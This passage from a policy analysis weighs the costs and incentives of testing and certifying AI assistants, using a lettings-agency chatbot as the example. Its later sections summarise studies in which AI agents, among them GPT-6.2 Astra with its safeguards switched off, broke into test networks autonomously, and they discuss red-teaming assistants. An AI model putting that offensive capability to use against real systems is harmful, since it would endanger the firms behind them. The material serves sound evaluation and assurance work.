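The two columns differ so much because missing a single requirement rules out full compliance. In 2023, each company faced around 450 detailed requirements and missed about 20 on average. A shorter list is much easier to meet in full. If each item had an independent 4.5% chance of lapsing, a company with five items would have all of them in place 79% of the time, and one with 42 items only 14%.

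Companies have the most trouble keeping up regular security testing, which had the lowest rate of full compliance of any requirement in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, only 47.6% of companies met it in full. These companies had an outside assessor due within months and faced penalties if they failed. The lettings agency would have no assessor or penalties to prompt it to retest the assistant each quarter.

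### What investigators found after breaches

Verizon also investigates thefts of card data. It reports that none of nearly 300 such breaches between 2010 and 2016 involved a company that fully complied with the payment-card standard at the time. This seems like strong evidence that compliance prevents breaches.

In routine interim checks between 2012 and 2016, at least 11% of companies complied fully. If compliance made no difference and investigators checked in the same way, at least 30 of the 300 companies should have been compliant, so low compliance in general does not explain the shortfall.

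But investigators check differently. They know that somebody broke in, and they follow the intruder's route until they find what failed. They may also find controls that the intruder switched off. Suppose such a search would find an average of eight lapses at any company, breached or not, which is fewer than 2% of 450 requirements. If lapses are scattered at random, the chance that a company has none is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, and there is a 90% chance that none of 300 companies is compliant. Verizon could therefore have got its result even if compliance prevented no breaches.

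Vijayan reports that the standards council treats any breach as proof of non-compliance, arguing that a fully compliant company cannot suffer one. On that definition, no breach could count as evidence against the standard. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told Vijayan that many breached companies had held a certificate just before the attack or even during it, as Target did. She thought this reflected both the assessors' subjective judgements and the limits of the controls.

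Comparing particular requirements is more informative. Of the companies that Verizon assessed after a breach, 80.1% failed the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23% of those it assessed routinely in 2016. Verizon also found lower compliance among breached companies for ten of the 12 requirements. Some of this difference is probably real, because unprotected card numbers are easier to steal. But the breached companies may have differed from the others in size or type, and investigators still had the advantage of hindsight.

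A convincing study would take the interim results for several thousand companies before any breaches, follow all of the companies for two years, and compare the breach rates of those that had complied with the rates of similar companies that had not. AI certification needs the same comparison. If a certified assistant misleads a tenant and the certifier replies that the vendor must have let its controls lapse, the agency should ask how often uncertified assistants fail.

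### Which conditions hold for AI

Cyber Essentials can be cheap and still useful because a short list of known controls deals with most of the threat, the threat changes slowly, checking the controls costs little, and losses can be measured well enough to show eventually whether the scheme works. These conditions hold only in part for a chat assistant or AI agent.

No short list of controls would make an assistant's answers reliable. A new rule for the assistant may fail or cause other faults, unlike a software update, which closes a known hole in every computer that installs it. Controls on what the assistant can do, such as a spending limit or a block on access to other tenants' records, are more promising because they do not depend on the model.

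Threats to AI systems change faster than those Cyber Essentials covers. The five controls that Such and colleagues studied are the same five that ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, listed in 2025. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and attackers keep finding new wordings. The harms change more slowly. A missed gas leak will be just as dangerous in ten years, so a list of things that must never happen would last longer than a list of attacks.

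A rule that software enforces takes little work to check. An assessor can try to book a £301 job and see at once whether the assistant's £300 limit works. Checking how the assistant handles gas reports takes the 300 varied messages from the earlier calculation, and another 300 after the next model change. A questionnaire could not replace these tests, because the agency cannot report an error rate it has never measured.

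For AI, losses are the hardest thing to measure. Card companies can trace fraud to a merchant by finding where the stolen cards were all used, and insurers can count claims. But when an agency's AI assistant gives a tenant bad advice, the tenant may never find out, and the agency may not connect a complaint with a chat two months earlier. Wrong payments and duplicate bookings appear in the accounts, so a certification scheme for AI could start by measuring those.

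Together these suggest what a basic certificate for an AI agent could cover today. For the lettings assistant, the list might be:

| Control | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|
| No job above £300 goes ahead without a person's approval | Try to book one for £301 |
| The assistant can open only the current tenant's records | Look at its permissions, then ask for a neighbour's details from a test account |
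| The gas emergency number heads every conversation | Open a chat on the website and on WhatsApp |
| The person on call can switch off bookings | Ask them to do it on a Saturday night |
| The vendor gives notice of every change of model | Read the contract and compare the current model with the one in the last notice |

An assessor could go through this in an afternoon. Gas leaks, leaked personal details and pranks made up 450 of the 1,000 units of harm in the earlier invented breakdown, and these controls would reduce all three. But the phone number on the screen helps only tenants who read it, and a gas leak can still get a routine appointment. Nearly all of the other 550 units depend on how well the assistant understands and answers a message, so the certificate would have to state clearly that nobody had tested that.

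## Price, insurance, accreditation and shared testing

An assessor could check that basic certificate in an afternoon, for about £800 at one published rate. Testing how well the assistant answers tenants costs several times as much. Insurance, accreditation, licensing and shared tests might each lower the price of a good test or make one easier to choose. AI agents can also now do some of the testers' work.

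### What a test costs

Most testing firms quote privately, but those that want to sell to UK public bodies list their prices in a government catalogue called G-Cloud. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* costs £950 to £1,250 a day. Another supplier's rate card, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists £1,200 a day for ordinary penetration testing, £1,600 for AI penetration testing and £2,000 for AI consultancy. An earlier card, *G Cloud 14* (2024), apparently from the same supplier, listed no AI testing.

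The number of days affects the cost more than the daily rate does. Three of the Singapore tests recorded the tester's hours, so we can estimate what similar work would cost at these rates, assuming an eight-hour day.

| Test in Singapore | Tester's hours | At £950 a day | At £1,600 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's driving-advice chatbot | 38 | £4,500 | £7,600 |
| Unique's investment assistant | 60 | £7,100 | £12,000 |
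| City Developments' internal chatbot | 240 | £28,500 | £48,000 |

The estimates are rough because the rates are for security specialists, but the tests covered more than security. The lettings agency would also need about 152 hours of its own staff's time in the first year, worth £3,800 at £25 an hour.

If the agency pays £500 a month for its assistant (an invented figure), even the middle test would cost more than a year's subscription. It would add 36p to 60p to the cost of each of the agency's 20,000 conversations. A company with two million conversations a year would pay less than a penny per conversation for the same test. Small deployers are at a disadvantage even when the price is fair, because a test costs about the same for customers of any size.

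Testing software can be even harder to afford. Advai, which tested CheckMate in Singapore, lists its platform at £30,000 a month, though the listing seems to date from 2024. *G-Cloud 15 Pricing Risk Assessment Services* (2026) lists a cheaper five-day assessment at £4,875 plus VAT, but the assessment covers an organisation's general security, not its AI.

Prices for AI certificates are harder to find. Certifiers usually quote for each client, and AIUC does not seem to publish a fee. The supplier that charges £1,600 a day for AI testing charges £1,500 a day for help with ISO 27001. At that rate, ten days of help with ISO/IEC 42001 would cost £15,000, excluding the certifier's fee.

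### Splitting the cost of one test

Much of the work in a test is the same for every lettings agency. Somebody has to write hundreds of repair requests, agree the right answers and check the scoring. If a test suite costs $60,000 to build, and connecting it to one agency's assistant, running it and reporting the results costs $3,000, then:

cost per deployer = $60,000 / number of deployers + $3,000

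| Deployers sharing the suite | Cost to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $63,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 |
| 40 | $4,500 |
| 400 | $3,150 |

Increasing the number of agencies from one to 40 saves each of them $58,500, but increasing it from 40 to 400 saves each only another $1,350. After that, the price can't fall much further unless the $3,000 of individual work becomes cheaper.

A shared suite fits each agency less well than a bespoke one. In the earlier invented breakdown of 1,000 units of harm, a shared suite could cover the 750 that come from gas leaks, other urgent faults, leaked details, pranks, slower service for tenants with poor English, and invented facts. The other 250 come from bills sent to the wrong person and from bookings, which depend on each agency's rules and contractors. With the other three factors as before (0.6, 0.5 and 0.8), the shared suite prevents 180 units of harm and a bespoke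 one covering everything prevents 240. The shared suite costs $25 for each unit prevented. Preventing the remaining 60 units costs $975 each if an agency has to buy a whole bespoke suite, but it could probably prevent some of them by adding 50 messages about bills from its own complaints log to the shared suite.

If a shared test suite misses a fault, every agency that relies on the suite misses it too. If three agencies using the same assistant each hire a tester with an independent 60% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 94% (1 − 0.4³). With one shared test, the chance stays at 60%. Separate tests have this advantage only if the agencies tell one another what they found, which they currently have little reason to do. A vendor can also tune its assistant to a suite it has seen, so the organiser needs to keep some of the test messages secret and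 replace them regularly.

Somebody also has to pay the initial $60,000, and each agency would rather let the others pay for the suite and then use it. If one of 40 agencies drops out, the other 39 pay only about $38 more each, but if most of them drop out, nobody builds the suite. A trade association, an insurer, a government or the vendor itself would have to organise it.

### Insurance

An insurer that covers an AI system's mistakes loses money when the system fails, so it has a reason to reward testing. It could ask for test results before offering cover, charge less for a system that did well, or refuse to pay if the customer ignored a known fault. Because it sees claims from many customers, it could also learn which tests predict losses.

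Suppose an insurer expects to pay £1,000 a year in AI claims for the agency, and a good test and repair would halve that. The insurer could then cut the premium by at most £500 a year, which would not cover a £7,100 test but would roughly cover a certificate priced like Cyber Essentials. Insurance is therefore more likely to spread cheap, standard checks than thorough bespoke ones. An insurer with 1,000 such customers could save £500,000 a year and might build the shared suite itself, unless it feared that customers would take their good results to a rival insurer that had paid nothing.

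Cyber insurance offers about 25 years of evidence on whether insurers can get their customers to improve security. Romanosky and colleagues (2019) read the policies and pricing rules that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged flat rates, others adjusted the premium for a firm's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of particular security controls. Researchers at RUSI concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. Heavy losses from ransomware then led many insurers to demand specific protections, such as a second login step, before they would offer cover. So insurers can change what their customers do, but they seem to have needed large, visible losses before they tried, and losses from AI advice are much harder to see.

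Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. In July 2026, Verisk did not yet know how many insurers were adopting its exclusions.

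If an American lettings agency's policy had the broadest AI exclusion and its AI assistant mishandled a gas report, the agency might have to pay for any injury itself. Without an exclusion, an ordinary policy may cover the loss because it does not mention AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists cyber, professional and property insurance among the existing policies that might pay for AI losses. Neither excluding AI nor covering it by default encourages testing. An insurer that excludes AI has no stake in whether the assistant works, and one that covers it unintentionally has probably never asked the agency whether it does.

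Insurance that explicitly covers AI could give insurers a reason to ask about testing. In March 2026 HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized firms. It covers injury, property damage and claims such as libel, and partner insurers will add it to their business policies once regulators approve (Musselwhite, 2026, *Munich Re’s HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*). In one of HSB's examples, which is close to the agency's business, an appliance shop's employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the resulting leak floods the customer's home. HSB does not seem to have announced any discount for tested systems.

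Insurance cover still has gaps. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* cites a report that found no standalone product from state-regulated insurers to replace the cover that American building contractors lose under AI exclusions. HSB's product is consistent with that finding because it is an addition to another policy. By contrast, when insurers excluded cyber risk from general policies, firms could already buy separate cyber insurance.

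Partnership on AI, a non-profit, expects insurance to increase demand for assurance eventually, but its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* calls insurance "not a ready-made lever". Insurers can't price AI risk without reliable tests, which the market lacks. Partnership on AI also points out that insurance mainly deals with legal liability. A tenant who waits a week for heating and never complains costs the insurer nothing, so the insurer has no financial reason to want that fault fixed. AIUC ties its certificate to insurance, but without published claims data, outsiders can't tell whether this improves its tests.

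### Accreditation and professional standards

A buyer who cannot judge testers could rely on someone else's assessment of them. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to provide such assessments. It could support professional certificates or a register for individual testers and auditors, certify particular processes such as bias audits, or rely on accreditation of the firms.

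Officials chose to start with people, mainly because they thought the market was too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Technical standards for AI testing are still changing, and certifying a process could lead people to think experts agree on it when they do not. A certified process is also hard to update. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms gave up because of the cost. Accreditation also needs settled standards, and assurance firms do such varied work that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for them all.

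There is no agreed list of what an AI assessor needs to know, and firms mostly train their own auditors because little of the available training is practical. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand law, particular industries and effects on society as well as the technology. The government therefore asked first for a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills, and a map of the information assessors need from clients. A certificate or register would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for security specialists.

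Older evidence gives the choice some support, since better-trained factory auditors reported more violations. But trained auditors still face pressure to keep their clients, and a register of individuals does little to reduce that pressure unless lenient work gets people removed from it.

By December 2026 the results were limited. The consortium meant to do the groundwork launched only in June and does not seem to have opened a register. Accreditation has moved faster than the roadmap implied, at least for firms that certify management systems, such as BSI. CREST, a non-profit that accredits security-testing firms, has approved the first ten providers under a new scheme, according to Security Arsenal's *CREST AI-Enabled Penetration Testing Accreditation* (2026). The scheme covers firms that use AI to test ordinary computer systems, but a small buyer could easily mistake its badge for accreditation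 to test AI.

Accreditation could help even if the accreditor makes mistakes. In the earlier lemons example, where half the sellers were thorough, buyers would pay only £10,500 for a test that costs a thorough firm £12,000. Suppose an accreditor approves 95% of the thorough firms and wrongly approves 40% of the others. About 70% of accredited firms are then thorough, and a test from an accredited firm is worth about £13,600 on average, so thorough firms can cover their costs and stay in business.

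Accreditation must not cost too much, though. If it costs £10,000 a year, a firm that does 20 tests a year has to add £500 to the price of each, which buyers would still pay. A firm that does five has to add £2,000, which raises its break-even price to £14,000. That is more than the test is worth to a buyer who knows only that the firm is accredited. The scheme would push out small, careful firms, which may be the ones most willing to work for a lettings agency.

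### Licensed verification bodies

Several American proposals go further and would have a public authority license private organisations to check AI systems. Supporters call these independent verification organisations. The authority would set how safe a system must be, the organisations would decide how to test that, and a company whose system passed would get some benefit.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that checks should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as major cyber-attacks or loss of control over AI, but voluntary for harm to individuals and property. Companies would volunteer because a certificate would help them win customers, clarify their legal position and give them access to insurance. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verifiers, accepts that some basic questions remain open, including whether there should be one verifier or several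 in competition. Checks on the lettings assistant would be voluntary. If verifiers competed, the vendor could again choose the most lenient one, as motorists in New York seem to have done with emissions tests, so verifiers would need to be inspected and face a real risk of losing their licences.

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, reviewed such plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*. The group sees real advantages in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It adds that experts disagree about which risks matter most, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Licensing would not correct those evaluations.

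The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change what employers do.

The danger of protecting companies is greatest where a certificate brings legal protection. California's Senate Bill 813, for instance, originally offered certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. Suppose a repair would cost a vendor £20,000 and prevent £30,000 of claims against it. If the vendor's certificate blocks 80% of those claims, the repair saves it only £6,000, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper. The loss then falls on tenants, or on the agency if tenants can still sue it. One answer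 would be to withhold the protection for any fault that the vendor knew about or that the verifier did not test for.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. The reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest included paying them from a central pool, so there is better evidence for this design than for competing verifiers paid by the companies they check. The design's weakness is political, because somebody has to provide the money and the authority.

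The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (30 September 2026), Duball reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed a commitment that includes independent audits. Desai asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit those auditors. The question is fair, even though Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance. Lawmakers in California, which wants compulsory audits, are still learning how evaluation can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). All this mainly concerns developers, so a small deployer would at best get better evidence about the model its assistant runs on.

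### Public testing and tests by suppliers

Governments can also pay for part of the testing. Singapore publishes its testing guidance free, so every deployer can use the same baseline without paying anyone to write it. Deployers must still do the testing themselves, which most small ones cannot do. Singapore's sandbox helps more by matching deployers with testers, but it had supported only 30 applications by May 2026, about 15 months after the pilot began. At that rate, supporting 1,000 small deployers would take about 40 years.

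The European Union has spent more on shared facilities. Since 2023 it has helped to fund four networks of centres for testing AI in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities, with a total budget of more than €220 million. The centres suit a start-up that has built a new surgical robot or weeding machine and cannot afford its own test hospital or farm. They are less useful for a chat assistant, which needs no laboratory, and they mostly serve companies that develop products rather than companies that rent them.

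The UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports new testing methods, not tests for particular deployers. The whole fund would pay for only 1,100 tests at £10,000 each, and many of the results would be out of date once the model changed. The government would probably achieve more by building shared test suites for common uses, such as repairs, bookings and debt advice, and paying to keep them current.

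The vendor is the simplest choice to organise the lettings agency's test because it already has a contract with every customer, controls the test copy and can fix most of what the tester finds. Split among 400 customers, a $60,000 suite would add $150 a year to each subscription, and the vendor could automate much of the $3,000 of work for each agency. Having the vendor organise the test would also stop agencies from waiting for one another to pay.

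The familiar objection is that the vendor would choose and pay its own examiner. Its customers could reduce this conflict by acting together. A users' group could pick the tester, with the fee coming out of subscriptions, and the tester could send its full report to the vendor and every customer at the same time. Each agency could then add its own 50 messages. The vendor may object that a rival will get hold of the report, and it could reasonably ask for 30 days to fix serious faults before customers see the details. No evidence yet shows how often vendors would agree to such terms.

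### AI agents as testers

If AI agents could test well for a few hundred dollars, a small deployer might not need to share a test with anyone. The best evidence on whether they can comes from computer security, where it is fairly easy to confirm whether a reported weakness is real.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers ran two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, one costing $18 an hour and the other $59. Each version reported 11 weaknesses in ten hours, but 55% of the cheaper version's reports were valid, compared with 82% for the other. Eight of the ten professionals reported nothing invalid. The $59 version still came second overall, behind one professional.

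The agents look much less cheap once the cost of checking their findings is included. The last column below is calculated as if a specialist charging $150 an hour spent an hour checking each reported weakness. The row for people shows the average for the ten professionals, at the same hourly rate rather than what the researchers paid them.

| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Reported | Valid | Cost per valid finding | With an hour's checking of each |
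|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ARTEMIS | $182 | 11 | 6 | $30 | $305 |
| Dearer ARTEMIS | $590 | 11 | 9 | $66 | $249 |
| Average professional | $1,500 | 7.1 | 6.9 | $217 | $372 |

The more expensive agent becomes the better buy once checking a finding takes more than about 23 minutes. A professional whose findings need no further checking, at $217, is cheaper than either agent with checking. But these figures give every finding equal weight, and the cheaper agent missed a serious weakness that 80% of the human testers found. They also exclude the cost of the researcher who watched every run and the university's IT staff, who monitored the network. The sample was small, and newer models now outperform the ones in the study.

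Later tests cost even less. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), three versions of Claude Opus, working inside specialised software, found between 27 and 31 confirmed weaknesses at $2.68 to $3.63 per weakness. The study estimates that a junior human tester would cost $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage, 10 to 21 times as much as the most expensive of these runs. But the test network was deliberately built with many weaknesses and, according to the study, human testers also provide judgement and advice on repairs. Without the specialised software, the newest version of Claude Opus found only 18 weaknesses at $8.26 each, partly because it pursued faults that did not exist.

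The hardest test so far used a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

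| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78%. The UK institute had spent five months building the network and had expected it to last much longer. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, so a small firm could not simply buy the same test for $168.

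Testing a system also takes more than breaking into it, because an intruder needs only one route and a client wants to know about all the serious ones, how to close them and which to close first. Still, the result shows that skill in finding weaknesses is no longer scarce or expensive, and that criminals with similar tools could attack firms that were once too small to be worth the effort.

### Who would read the results

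Professional testers have been cautious about letting AI run whole tests. In a survey by CREST, 47% of organisations used AI to help write reports and 44% to scan for weaknesses, but only 9% used agents that test on their own. CREST's members sell human testing, and the figures may already be out of date. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to have both AI and people review AI findings and to invest in people as well as tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

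Unchecked AI-generated findings can leave a firm worse off. SANS, a security training company, describes a surge of AI-generated reports to programmes that pay people for finding software faults. Many looked polished but had little evidence, and staff spent time finding out that they were wrong. A 40-person agency that received 60 such reports at once might ignore them all, as Target's security team did with its alerts.

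Staff at the lettings agency can recognise the assistant's booking mistakes, even though they can't judge whether a weakness in a server is real. The repairs manager knows, for example, that a tenant who smells gas should not be given a routine appointment. An AI agent could write 300 messages reporting a smell of gas, send them to the test copy of the assistant, check what it booked and refer the doubtful cases to the manager. It could repeat this after every change of model, which no small firm could afford with human testers. The agency would still need the vendor's permission to test, its own rules on what counts as a failure, and the vendor's help in fixing most of the problems.

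A lower price can make testing worth buying even for a deployer with little expertise. In the earlier comparison, a test alone raised the share of harm that such a deployer prevented from 0.6% to 3.6%. If the assistant would cause £50,000 of harm a year with no checks at all (an invented figure), the test is worth £1,500. That is too little to justify paying £7,100, but enough to justify spending £150 on an AI agent and £500 on staff time, provided the agent finds as much as a human tester would.

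The agency could then hire a specialist for half a day, at about £800, to go through the agent's findings with the repairs manager and decide what to press the vendor for. If that raised the share of discovered harm that gets fixed from 30% to 50%, the agency would prevent 6% of all harm, compared with 0.6% without any test. The testing and review together would then be worth £2,700 (5.4% of £50,000). Half a day of the specialist's time would be worth more spent on this review than on testing.
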